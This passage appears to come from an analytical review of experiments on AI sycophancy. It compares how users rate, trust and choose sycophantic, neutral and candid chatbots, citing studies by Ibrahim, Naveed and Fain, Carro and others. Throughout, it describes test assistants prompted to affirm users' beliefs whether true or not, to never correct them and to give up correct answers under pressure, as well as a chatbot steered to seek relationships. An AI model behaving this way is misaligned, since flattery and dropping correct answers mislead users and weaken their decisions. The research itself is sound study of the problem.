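Testing two more chatbots would help separate the effects of validation and agreement. One would give facts that support the user's view, without validating the user: "Guns are the leading cause of death among American children and teenagers." The other would validate the user but give opposing facts: "It makes sense to care about people's safety. But most prisoners who had a gun during their crime did not get it from a shop." Validation would be the better explanation if people enjoyed the second chatbot nearly as much as an ordinary sycophantic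 one, and agreement would be the better explanation if they preferred the first chatbot to the second.

Removing the facts may also have changed the rest of the conversation. A chatbot that cannot cite evidence has to fill its replies with something else, perhaps more validation if it is sycophantic and more questions if it is disagreeable. The sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots may therefore have differed more in manner without facts than with them.

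If people mainly enjoy validation, a chatbot could acknowledge why someone cares about an issue, present the evidence on both sides and lose little of its appeal. But if they mainly enjoy agreement, many users would rate that chatbot lower, however kindly it spoke.

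## Three weeks of use, and a free choice between three assistants

The experiments on personal conflicts and politics do not show whether people like sycophancy or only dislike being contradicted. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. Between January and April 2026, they ran five preregistered experiments on personal advice with 3,075 participants in the United States. Participants felt better supported by the sycophantic assistant, but after a single conversation they rated its information no higher. A narrow majority chose it over two alternatives.

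### The same tone, a different stance

All the assistants ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so that they would differ only in how they treated the user's views. The sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views and reasoning, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of the experiments added a challenging assistant, which questioned the user and offered counterarguments. The researchers created it by inserting a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

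This design rules out some less interesting explanations for the sycophantic assistant's higher ratings. They cannot be due to a better model, or to instructions that made it friendly and its rival curt. Rudeness was a concern with the machine-like replies in Cheng and colleagues' written dilemmas. Dislike of criticism cannot explain the neutral assistant's lower ratings either, because that assistant did not criticise anyone.

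However, the assistants may have differed in warmth despite their identical instructions, because the editing that removed validating phrases from the neutral replies may have removed sympathy too. If a user is thinking of dropping a friend who always cancels, "That sounds tiring" is sympathy and "You deserve better" is validation, but an editor looking for affirming phrases might well delete both. The neutral assistant may therefore have been less warm than a tactful human adviser who takes no side, and ordinary sympathy could account for part of the difference in ratings.

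The sycophantic assistant also combined agreement with validation, so these experiments cannot show whether people enjoyed the agreement or the validation. They add nothing to what the political experiments showed on that question.

### Ratings after one conversation

In one experiment, 391 participants described a personal situation they wanted advice on, discussed it with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, and rated four kinds of support. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would give a higher score than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one.

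| Support | Meaning | Advantage of the sycophantic assistant (Cohen's d) | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteem | Validation and recognition of strengths | 0.73 | 70 in 100 |
| Emotional | Understanding and care | 0.54 | 65 in 100 |
| Certainty | Confidence and clarity on next steps | 0.39 | 61 in 100 |
| Informational | Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 (not significant) | 52 in 100 |

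The largest effect, on esteem support, is the least surprising because esteem support includes validation. The sycophantic assistant's high scores for it partly reflect the success of the researchers' instructions. Emotional support is better evidence of appeal, since an assistant could show understanding and care without taking the user's side.

Informational support is the measure closest to a rating of the advice itself. With 391 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.27, so a small advantage for either assistant is possible. The neutral assistant was built to present several perspectives, and the measure included new perspectives, but users did not rate it detectably higher.

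Ibrahim and colleagues had asked another 228 people how important each kind of support would be from a chatbot or from someone close to them. People wanted emotional and esteem support far more from the person than from the chatbot (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), and informational support about equally from both. The sycophantic assistant was therefore strongest at the kinds of support people say they want mainly from friends and family. A company that relied on these answers might wrongly expect its users not to care whether an assistant is sycophantic.

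### Twelve conversations over three weeks

The longest experiment had 1,364 participants, chosen to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. They were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group without one. Those with an assistant talked to it four times a week for three weeks. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations.

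Participants chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had designed around actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Frank advice could be useful in these situations, so if people rate candour more highly when they need it, the ratings had a fair chance of showing it.

Participants favoured the sycophantic assistant on most measures. The table compares it with the neutral assistant and shows the trend in participants' ratings from session to session.

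| Rating after each session | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Over three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the assistant | Higher | Rose, and rose faster than with the neutral assistant |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | Higher | Flat or slightly down |
| Mood after the conversation | Higher | Flat or slightly down |
| Intention to act on the advice | Higher | Flat or slightly down |
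| Certainty about one's own view | No significant difference | Flat or slightly down |

The sycophantic assistant also scored higher than the challenging one on all five.

Participants also came to feel more understood by the neutral assistant. Neither assistant could remember the user, so the rise common to both probably came from the participants, who may have become better at explaining themselves to a chatbot or more used to confiding in one. Only the additional rise with the sycophantic assistant is evidence about sycophancy.

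The higher rating for helpfulness seems to conflict with the result for informational support. The whole explanation may be that twelve ratings per person can reveal a smaller difference than one rating can. But "helpful" is also broader than "informational support". Someone who comes away calmer after worrying about a friendship all day could fairly call the conversation helpful even if she learned nothing new.

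Intending to act on advice resembles demonstrated trust, and people probably often act on such intentions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that 75 percent of participants followed GPT-4o's advice after a 20-minute discussion. But sycophantic advice is easier to follow. If a user wants to skip a cousin's wedding and the assistant tells him to put himself first, he can follow its advice by doing what he already meant to do. If a challenging assistant tells him to ring his cousin, following its advice takes more effort. He might trust both assistants equally and still intend to follow only the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of other people, which fits this explanation.

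Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to people close to them. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, on a seven-point scale (d = 0.33). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Participants still leaned slightly towards friends and family. Participants using the sycophantic assistant felt almost as well understood by it as by other people (a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral assistant). They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

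The researchers estimated how much of the shift in advice-seeking could be explained by other ratings. The estimates were 59 percent for feeling understood, 48 percent for helpfulness and 34 percent for good mood. They add up to 141 percent because the ratings overlap, so they are not separate shares. The researchers also did not randomly assign how understood participants felt, so a participant who was coming to like the assistant for some other reason might have given it higher scores on everything.

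Of the participants with an assistant, 84.3 percent completed all twelve sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three assistants. This is weak evidence that people found all three tolerable, because participants received a 10-dollar bonus for finishing, and with about 340 people in each group, the test could have missed a difference of up to about five percentage points. The similar rates are more useful as a check on the other results, because they make it less likely that the challenging assistant's later ratings came only from people who tolerated it.

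### Does the appeal wear off?

Over three weeks, participants kept rating the sycophantic assistant as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and its lead in understanding grew. The ratings show little sign that people tired of the flattery.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a related trait for longer and found a different result. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in getting to know the user, while the least was cold and formal.

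In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise. Participants rated the two kinds of chatbot almost equally helpful, and these ratings stayed stable over the month.

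At those rates, the 11-point lead would have shrunk to about 7 points over twelve sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues might have missed a slow fall in the sycophantic assistant's own ratings, since 0.17 points per session adds up to only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale by the twelfth session. A one-third drop in its lead would have been easier to see, and its lead on feeling understood grew.

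The trials differ most on how well understood participants felt. In the four-week trial, participants felt less understood over time, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking versions. One possible reason is that a chatbot's jokes and claims about its own life may lose their appeal after two weeks, while a user who brings a new problem each time can be reassured about something new. The designs also differed. Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with cold ones, while Ibrahim and colleagues tried to hold tone constant. Some of the British participants also spent the month debating government policy, which gave them fewer chances to feel understood.

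People may keep using an assistant even after they enjoy it less, so a falling satisfaction score would be poor evidence that they will leave. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. Relationship-seeking chatbots lost much of their appeal, but participants became sadder each week about ending the conversations, and those chatbots increased people's intention to seek AI companionship.

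### A choice between three assistants

In the last experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. The assistants appeared in random order as Models A, B and C, with nothing to indicate how they differed. Participants then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to.

Most participants (273, or 54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic assistant. The test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that the other two received 125 and 102 votes (25.0 and 20.4 percent), but it doesn't show which received more. Participants were no more likely to choose the assistant they had encountered first.

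The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent of participants, which the researchers describe as significantly above chance. Chance is one third with three assistants. The result is only just above half, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 50 to 59 percent. It is therefore much less certain that most people prefer sycophancy than that it is the most popular of these three styles, since participants chose the sycophantic assistant more than twice as often as either of the others.

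The votes also give a range for how many people would choose the sycophantic assistant if the neutral one were the only alternative. The 273 people who put the sycophantic assistant first would presumably still choose it, so its share would be at least 54.6 percent. If everyone who chose the challenging assistant had the sycophantic one as a second choice, its share would be 75 percent, or almost 80 if the challenging assistant was the one with 125 votes. That seems unlikely, since people who like being challenged would probably prefer the neutral assistant to the sycophantic one, so the true figure may well be near the lower end.

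A choice like this shows how many users prefer each assistant, which average ratings do not. Imagine ten users who try two assistants. Six of them rate the sycophantic one 6 and the candid one 5, and the other four rate them 3 and 6. The candid assistant has the higher average, 5.4 against 4.8, yet six of the ten would choose the sycophantic one. A company would need both measures to see what the majority prefers and how much the minority dislikes flattery.

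Choosing an assistant also made participants weigh kindness against objectivity. On a rating form, they could score one assistant high for kindness and another high for objectivity without saying which mattered more to them. However, they chose after only three turns with each assistant, and Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions in short trials overstate lasting appeal. Users may need more than three turns to see the value of a good objection, whereas a sympathetic reply is pleasant at once.

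### Why people chose as they did

People who picked the sycophantic assistant were much more likely than the others to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging assistant to say it was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. All three groups were about equally likely to mention how useful the advice was.

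Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people preferred the sycophantic assistant for making them feel understood and "not for the quality of its advice". The second half of this conclusion is too strong. The groups gave useful advice as a reason at similar rates, which means only that this reason did not distinguish them. If 40 percent of each group had given it, 40 percent of those who chose the sycophantic assistant would still have chosen it partly for its advice. People's explanations of a choice they have just made also may not identify its real causes.

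In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, where each participant talked to only one assistant, people described the sycophantic and candid assistants as objective equally often. After trying three assistants, some people evidently connected being challenged with objectivity and chose the one that challenged them for that reason. Others may have made the same connection and still preferred the assistant they felt understood them.

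### The people who chose another assistant

The 227 people who turned down the sycophantic assistant are too many to dismiss as eccentric. At least one participant in five wanted to keep talking to an assistant that had just argued with them about their own life.

In the three-week experiment, the main effects of sycophancy did not depend on how agreeable participants were, how strong their social networks were or how much they already trusted advice from AI. In the single-conversation experiment, frequent and infrequent users of AI responded in much the same way. These characteristics may therefore not help much to predict who would prefer a challenging assistant.

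The same person may also want different things at different times, such as comfort after a break-up and hard questions before resigning from a job. Preferences did not vary significantly with the topic of conversation, but this was a weak test because the 500 people were divided among many topics. If preferences do vary by occasion, some of those 227 would have chosen the sycophantic assistant on another day, and some of the people who chose it would have picked a different one.

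One response is to let users choose the style they want. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because most of their participants chose the sycophantic assistant. But those participants saw only three replies from each assistant, with no labels describing their styles. A real product would name its settings, and fewer people might choose one called "agrees with you even when you are wrong" than chose Model B. In the earlier experiment, warning labels to that effect slightly lowered people's intention to return to a sycophantic assistant. Even a small effect could turn a narrow majority into a minority, though many people would still choose the sycophantic assistant.

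## A candid assistant against the ordinary chatbot

A company deciding how agreeable its chatbot should be needs to know whether users would rate a more candid version lower than the current one, and a more sycophantic version higher. The experiments on personal conflicts, politics and longer use leave both questions largely open.

Naveed and Fain compared a default chatbot with one candid and two sycophantic versions of the same model. Participants rated the candid version lower than the default, but rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than it.

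### Four versions of one model

All four versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The candid version, which Naveed and Fain call "objective", had instructions to point out flawed assumptions even when nobody asked, and not to change its position just because the user insisted. The soft-sycophantic version agreed first, raised any concerns gently and moved towards the user's view when the user objected. The hard-sycophantic version had instructions never to tell users they were wrong, even when its own information contradicted them.

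Suppose a user writes that a four-day week should be standard because people would get just as much done. The candid version might reply that this could hold in some offices, but a nurse cannot fit five days of patients into four. The soft version might praise the point about productivity and then ask whether hospitals would need a slightly different arrangement. The hard version might say "Exactly" and give two more reasons.

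Unlike the disapproving and disagreeable assistants in the earlier experiments, the candid assistant was also free to agree with users, so it more closely resembles one a company might release.

Naveed and Fain first ran the versions through published tests. Their main accuracy test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The table gives the results of this and five other tests, in percent.

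| Behaviour | Candid | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after repeated pressure | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Clears both parties to a quarrel when each tells the story | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Validates the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Avoids direct disagreement | 54.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
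| Gives more positive feedback on work the user claims to like | 65.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 90.4 |

In the last row, 50 percent would mean that the user's liking for the work made no difference.

All the versions scored between 53.0 and 54.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge in which no user pushes for an answer, so the gap in the first row comes mostly from how readily each version gave in to pressure from the user. Even the candid version changed its answer in the first two rounds on 29 percent of the questions, though it ended up with the right answer on many of these.

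### What candour cost

For the ratings, 200 people in the United States each had three conversations with one of the versions. The topics were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each conversation, participants rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Participants trusted the candid version's information and reasoning less than the default's (an average of 3.73 vs. 4.26) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 vs. 4.41). They also rated it lower than the hard-sycophantic version for treating their viewpoint respectfully (3.66 vs. 4.47).

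The next table shows how many points lower participants rated the candid version than each of the others. Naveed and Fain adjusted the differences for topic and for participants' initial opinion, confidence and topic familiarity. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Rating | Below the default | Below soft-sycophantic | Below hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.78 [0.53, 1.03] | 0.71 [0.44, 0.97] | 0.81 [0.56, 1.06] |
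| Satisfaction | 0.64 [0.39, 0.90] | 0.47 [0.18, 0.76] | 0.52 [0.22, 0.81] |
| Trust | 0.52 [0.25, 0.78] | no significant gap reported | no significant gap reported |

These are large differences for a five-point scale. With about 50 participants per version, the intervals imply that participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.65 points. On that estimate, the candid version and the default differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in trust, 1.0 in satisfaction and 1.2 in respect. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the disapproving assistant scored only about 0.3 standard deviations below the sycophantic one.

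The contrast is partly due to these figures using each person's average over three conversations. But even if each person's three ratings were unrelated, the gaps would still be between 0.45 and 0.7 standard deviations. An assistant that could agree with people seems to have lost more approval than one that condemned every user's conduct.

Participants still rated the candid version above the midpoint of 3 on all three measures, with the average answer just short of "agree". Their conversations with it were also no shorter, averaging 3.57 exchanges compared with 3.38 for the default, a difference well within chance. The length of these conversations is only weak evidence that participants found the candid version tolerable, since the instructions asked for at least four exchanges (a fault in the interface let some people stop earlier).

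The questionnaire also asked whether the chatbot had helped participants think more deeply, considered several perspectives fairly, argued persuasively and encouraged them to consider other viewpoints. A candid assistant might do well on these questions, but Naveed and Fain report results by version only for respect, satisfaction and trust. They did not ask whether participants would use the chatbot again. If someone was annoyed by an argument about plastics but still thought it worth having, the published ratings would reflect only the annoyance.

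### Why more sycophancy gained nothing

People may like extra sycophancy, and the study may have been too small to detect it. If the sycophantic versions had a true advantage of 0.3 standard deviations over the default, a comparison of two groups of 50 would detect it only about one time in three, and less often after a correction for multiple comparisons.

However, the estimates give little sign of a hidden gain from sycophancy. Subtracting the table's columns shows that participants were slightly less satisfied with the sycophantic versions than with the default, by 0.17 points for the soft version and 0.12 for the hard one. On respect, the soft version scored 0.07 points below the default and the hard one 0.03 above it. Each of these differences is uncertain by roughly 0.3 points in either direction, so a small gain is possible, but one as large as the loss from candour is very unlikely.

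The scale may also have left too little room for improvement. An average satisfaction of 4.41 means at least 41 percent of the ratings were 5, and a participant who would give the default a 5 cannot rate a sycophantic version higher. But a ceiling would not explain why the default had the highest average for both satisfaction and trust. Trust also had more room to rise and did not, which is compatible with Yu and Rau's finding that trust falls when validation becomes effusive, although the differences here are too small to count as support.

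Making people choose between chatbots is one way to avoid the ceiling effect in ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues did this, but they didn't include a default chatbot among the options. Offering people the default and a more sycophantic version side by side would show whether the many ratings of five hide a preference.

Naveed and Fain favour a third explanation, which is that the default was already so sycophantic that more sycophancy made little difference. Their tests support this more for some behaviours than for others. The default was almost two thirds of the way from the candid version to the hard-sycophantic one on validation, and about three quarters of the way on avoiding direct disagreement. But it was only 30 percent of the way on giving up correct answers and 12 percent on absolving both parties in a quarrel.

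Participants rated the candid version well below the other three, which scored about the same. The bottom three rows of the table of behaviours, which mostly concern manner, show much the same pattern, but the top two do not. The hard-sycophantic version gave up correct answers far more often than the default and cleared both parties more than twice as often, yet its ratings were no higher. This suggests that participants were responding more to how the chatbot treated them than to whether it would abandon its judgment to please them. With only four versions, though, many other differences between them would fit the ratings equally well. Participants also had only a few exchanges about plastics, which may have given them little chance to see the hard-sycophantic version abandon its judgment.

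The default may also rate highest because its developers tuned it on human ratings, which may already have brought it close to the manner people like most. A few paragraphs of instructions for either more candour or more flattery would then be more likely to lower its ratings than to raise them. If so, the study compared a heavily tuned product with a first draft of a candid assistant, and a company that tuned a candid assistant with equal care could expect to lose less approval.

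Two other experiments included a default chatbot. Lee reports that people in Hall and Hart's experiment enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as a validating one. If Hall and Hart divided their 438 participants evenly, each group was almost three times as large as the groups discussing policy, so a small sample is less likely to explain the similar scores. The result also extends the pattern to relationship problems, where people may want validation more than they do in a debate about working hours.

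In the other experiment, described by the psychology news site PsyPost, 163 people in Italy had an unstructured eight-minute chat with a warm and human-like chatbot, a factual and unemotional one, or one on its default setting. Participants rated the warm chatbot higher than the default, and the default much like the factual one. The experiment varied tone rather than agreement, so perhaps users want more warmth than an ordinary chatbot offers, but not more agreement. However, the studies used different measures, and their default chatbots may not have been equally warm.

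### What the lower ratings measure

Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy–approval gap, meaning that the version most likely to keep a correct answer under pressure was also the one users approved of least. They say this does not mean users preferred wrong answers. They measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in conversations about policy, where there was often no correct answer to keep. Participants never saw the candid version stand firm on a fact while another version gave way, so they had no reason to give it credit for doing so.

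The candid version's manner may also have lowered its ratings, since its instructions changed its manner as well as its judgment. It was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, be brief and avoid softening corrections so much that they became unclear. The instructions for both sycophantic versions called for warmth. A participant might have accepted the objection about nurses from an assistant that first showed some interest in why she wanted a shorter week. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed it.

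The contrast with Cheng and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that the candid assistant lost approval because of its manner. Their disapproving assistant took a much harsher position but was polite and empathic, and it lost less approval. This is only a clue, because the topics, models and comparison conditions all differed, but it fits the effect of warmth on moral trust in their written dilemmas.

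The lower trust in the candid version may have been partly reasonable. Its instructions told it to admit uncertainty with phrases such as "you may want to verify this", and a participant who took that advice seriously should agree less strongly that she trusted the information. The sycophantic versions were discouraged from expressing doubt, which could have led participants to trust them more than they deserved. But admitting doubt cannot fully explain the lower trust. If it did, the candid version should have scored below the two sycophantic versions at least as clearly as it scored below the default, and Naveed and Fain report a significant gap only with the default.

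Some participants may have disliked becoming less sure of themselves. Participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9 percent of conversations with the candid version and 3.6 percent of those with the default, a difference of about ten conversations in every hundred. If participants had given all ten the lowest satisfaction rating, 1, instead of the default's average of 4.41, the candid version's average would have fallen by 0.35 points, about half of the observed gap. They are unlikely to have reacted so strongly, so lost confidence probably explains much less than half of the gap.

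Naveed and Fain do not report whether the candid version's ratings depended on whether it agreed with the participant, though their data could show this. Since it formed its own view of each argument, it presumably supported some participants and disputed others. If the participants it supported rated it nearly as high as the default, then disagreement lowered its approval. If they rated it low as well, its blunt manner would be the better explanation.

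The paper reports that conversations with the candid version moved people's opinions against the three proposals by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, relative to the default. The candid version may have tended to argue against the proposals. If so, it would have agreed with participants who opposed a plastics ban, and their ratings would be the ones to examine. Alternatively, most participants may have supported the proposals, and the candid version may have argued against whatever they said.

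### Feedback on people's own writing

In a second study, another 198 people used the same four versions to improve two emails: a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and a request to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each draft alone, asked for feedback at least twice and made the changes themselves. All the versions had instructions to point out problems but not rewrite the email.

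The participants did not rate the assistant, so the only evidence for the accuracy–approval gap comes from the policy discussions. This is unfortunate because people who ask for feedback on a draft have invited criticism, and might resent it less than people who have only offered an opinion.

The amount participants added to their emails gives a rough idea of how seriously they took the feedback. Those who used the candid version added 14.7 words per email on average, compared with 8.9 for the default, 6.7 for the soft-sycophantic version and 8.8 for the hard-sycophantic version. Only the difference between the candid and soft versions was statistically significant. The number of exchanges was about the same for all four. Participants evidently did not ignore the candid version, but they may have written more because it found more fault, rather than because they trusted it more.

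The extra words did not produce detectably better emails. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback. The average improvement ranged from 0.24 points with the hard-sycophantic version to 0.34 with the candid one. After adjustment for first-draft quality, the final scores for all four versions were within 0.05 points of one another.

These emails may have been too easy to show the benefits of candour. Almost two thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and they were told what each email had to include. The shared instructions may also have made the versions of the assistant more alike, since even the hard-sycophantic one had to find something to correct. A harder task, such as a grant application that a panel will reject if its budget does not add up, would give frank criticism more chance to visibly improve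 the result. Users could then rate the assistants quite differently after the panel's decision than straight after the chat.

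## Factual questions: an experiment in which agreement lowered trust

Carro's 2024 experiment used factual questions, which, unlike a debate about plastics or most quarrels, have correct answers that a sycophantic assistant can get wrong. Participants trusted the sycophantic assistant less than standard ChatGPT, a result in the opposite direction from the larger, later studies of personal conflicts and politics.

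### Three questions and an optional assistant

The 100 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia or Canada, and Carro divided them into two groups of 50. Each person answered three questions, such as "In what month did Napoleon Bonaparte die?" The questions were hard enough that help was worthwhile, but each had few enough plausible answers that anyone could guess.

Participants wrote down a first answer, checked it with the assistant and then gave a final answer. One group used standard ChatGPT. The other used a customised version told to affirm the user's beliefs, true or not, and never to correct the user. Everyone had to use the assistant on the first question. On the other two, they could rely on their own knowledge instead, but could not look anything up elsewhere.

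In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people (94 percent) trusted the assistant on all three questions, meaning they consulted it and gave its answer as their own. In the sycophantic group, 29 of 50 (58 percent) did, a difference of 36 points. The standard error of the difference is about 7.7 points, which gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval from 21 to 51 points. The experiment is too small to measure the size of the effect precisely, but chance is a poor explanation for it.

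The measure also made it easier for the sycophantic assistant to score well. Suppose a participant guesses that Napoleon died in August. ChatGPT tells her it was May, and she counts as trusting it only if she changes her answer. The sycophantic assistant tells her August is right, and she counts as trusting it if she keeps her answer, which she might have done without any assistant. Most of the 21 people who did not follow the sycophantic assistant throughout had presumably stopped consulting it, since they would otherwise have had to change a guess after hearing it was right.

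The optional questions therefore recorded a small amount of actual return, while most of the other experiments measured only intentions to return. But participants returned within minutes, and for a task they had not chosen.

### Whether the distrust depended on seeing the answers

Someone who learns that an assistant has confirmed a wrong answer may distrust it because of the mistake rather than the sycophancy. To separate the two, Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. Carro concludes that sycophancy lowered trust whether or not participants could check the answers.

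The study measured reported trust with a questionnaire that participants completed before and after the task. They rated eight statements, such as "I am wary of the LLM", from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The p-value in the table is the probability of a change at least that large if there had been no real change.

| Assistant | Saw the correct answers | Change in reported trust | p-value |
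|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Yes | Fell | 0.0016 |
| Sycophantic | No | No significant change | 0.26 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Rose | 0.011 |
| ChatGPT | No | Rose | 0.030 |

In the top two rows, trust in the sycophantic assistant fell significantly only among people who saw the answers. That alone does not show that the halves differed, so it does not necessarily contradict Carro's conclusion. If each half had 25 people whose responses varied to the same degree, the p-values correspond to changes of about 3.5 and 1.2 standard errors. If trust fell in both halves, the difference between the falls would have a p-value of about 0.1, so seeing the answers may or may not have affected how far trust fell.

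The second and fourth rows are a better test because they compare the two assistants among people who never saw the answers. On the same assumptions, trust in the sycophantic assistant fell a little while trust in ChatGPT rose, and the difference between those changes would have a p-value of about 0.02. This supports Carro's claim, but it depends on a fall in trust that the paper does not report separately for people who never saw the answers.

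Participants' behaviour is more informative. In the sycophantic assistant's group, 16 of the 25 people who had not seen the answers followed it throughout (64 percent), as did 13 of the 25 who had (52 percent), a difference well within chance. Only three people in the whole ChatGPT group did not follow it throughout, so even if all three were among the 25 who had not seen the answers, 88 percent of that half did follow it. The sycophantic assistant was therefore at least 24 points behind ChatGPT among people who had no proof that it was wrong, though the interval around that minimum only just excludes zero.

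Of the 16 people who followed the assistant without seeing the answers, 15 called it unreliable. They didn't need to trust the assistant to follow it, because it had repeated their own guess and they had submitted that guess. Twelve of the 16 said they doubted its answers because it agreed with what they already believed. Of everyone in the sycophantic group who had not seen the answers, only two said anything positive. One called the assistant reliable, and the other said "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

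### An exaggerated assistant and 70 exclusions

Carro names the exaggeration as the main limitation. The assistant was told to give "praise, support, and agreement at all times" in an enthusiastic tone, so participants received compliments as well as confirmation. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the distrust. Participants cited the agreement when explaining their distrust, but people irritated by gushing praise may mention the agreement first because it is an easier reason to defend.

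Unlike most users, participants had also followed instructions for questioning the assistant, and some blamed those instructions, or the customised version of ChatGPT, for its behaviour. When Carro asked whether they would use language models in future, 38 percent of the sycophantic group said they would under different conditions, for instance with standard ChatGPT or with a prompt that left out their own beliefs. They seem to have lost confidence in this assistant rather than in chatbots generally. Most participants had already used chatbots a good deal, so they could compare this one with their earlier experience.

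The exclusions are a more serious problem. Carro rejected 70 of 170 participants, some because they had not followed the instructions and others because the customised assistant had malfunctioned and given accurate answers instead of sycophantic ones. The malfunction could remove people only from the sycophantic group. Those people had seen the assistant correct somebody and might have trusted it more, so excluding them probably widened the gap in trust between the groups. The result applies to an assistant that always agrees, unlike commercial chatbots.

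Even if all 70 had belonged to the sycophantic group and would have followed the assistant throughout, that group's rate would have been 99 out of 120, or 83 percent, still below the 94 percent for ChatGPT. The malfunctions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But Carro does not report how many people each group lost for ignoring instructions. If 35 of the 70 came from the ChatGPT group and none of them would have followed it, its rate would drop to 55 percent and the comparison could reverse. I would not expect anything close to that extreme, but the published numbers do not rule it out.

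Participants also used the assistant only briefly, for three questions in less than half an hour. Carro suggests that trust may need more time and feedback to form. More time could also have made the sycophancy more obvious, since each additional question would give participants another chance to see the assistant agree with a wild guess.

### Why an assistant that repeats your guess is no help

Carro told participants that they could keep using the assistant if they found it trustworthy and useful. Trustworthiness and usefulness are different judgments, and an assistant that repeats your guess isn't useful, whether or not you think it is honest.

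Suppose a user thinks Napoleon died in August, with a one in four chance of being right. She can ask a sycophantic assistant, which always agrees, or an ordinary chatbot, which names the right month nine times in ten and is equally likely to name any of the other eleven when it is wrong.

| | Sycophantic assistant | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it says August if August is right | 100% | 90% |
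| Chance that it says August if August is wrong | 100% | about 1% |
| Chance that August is right once it has said so | 25% | about 97% |
| Chance of a correct final answer if she always follows it | 25% | 90% |

A reply is evidence only if different facts would probably have led to a different reply. The ordinary chatbot would almost never say August unless August were right, so its agreement should make the user nearly certain. The sycophantic assistant would say August whether or not it was right, so its agreement should not change her confidence.

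A participant who understood this would stop consulting the sycophantic assistant even if she had nothing against it, because skipping it would save typing without making her answers less accurate. The 36-point gap may therefore reflect how useful people found the two assistants as much as how far they trusted them. Asking participants to rate usefulness and honesty separately would have helped, as would a question on which the sycophantic assistant could offer more than a verdict on their guess.

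The same reasoning suggests why sycophancy could raise trust when users ask for personal advice, as it did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A user who wanted comfort got some from an assistant that took her side, even if its verdict carried no information, whereas someone who wants to know a month gets nothing from an assistant that just agrees.

If users reliably abandoned assistants that gave them no information, companies would have less reason to build such assistants for factual work. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which covered a broad set of decision tasks fixed in advance, found little evidence that users' choices or market forces push AI towards more distorting sycophancy. According to its conclusion, subjects closer to people's identities, such as politics, may be different.

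### When people do not recognise the echo

Carro's participants could easily notice the repetition because they typed a month and got the same month back. An assistant can also echo a belief by supplying new examples that fit it. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that such examples can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly well, if she does not know how the assistant chose them.

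Suppose a puzzle has a hidden rule that produces sets of three numbers. The user has seen 2-4-6 and thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "numbers that go up by two". For simplicity, assume the next example can only be 8-10-12 or 2-8-14. The "even numbers" rule produces each of them half the time, while the "numbers that go up by two" rule produces only 8-10-12.

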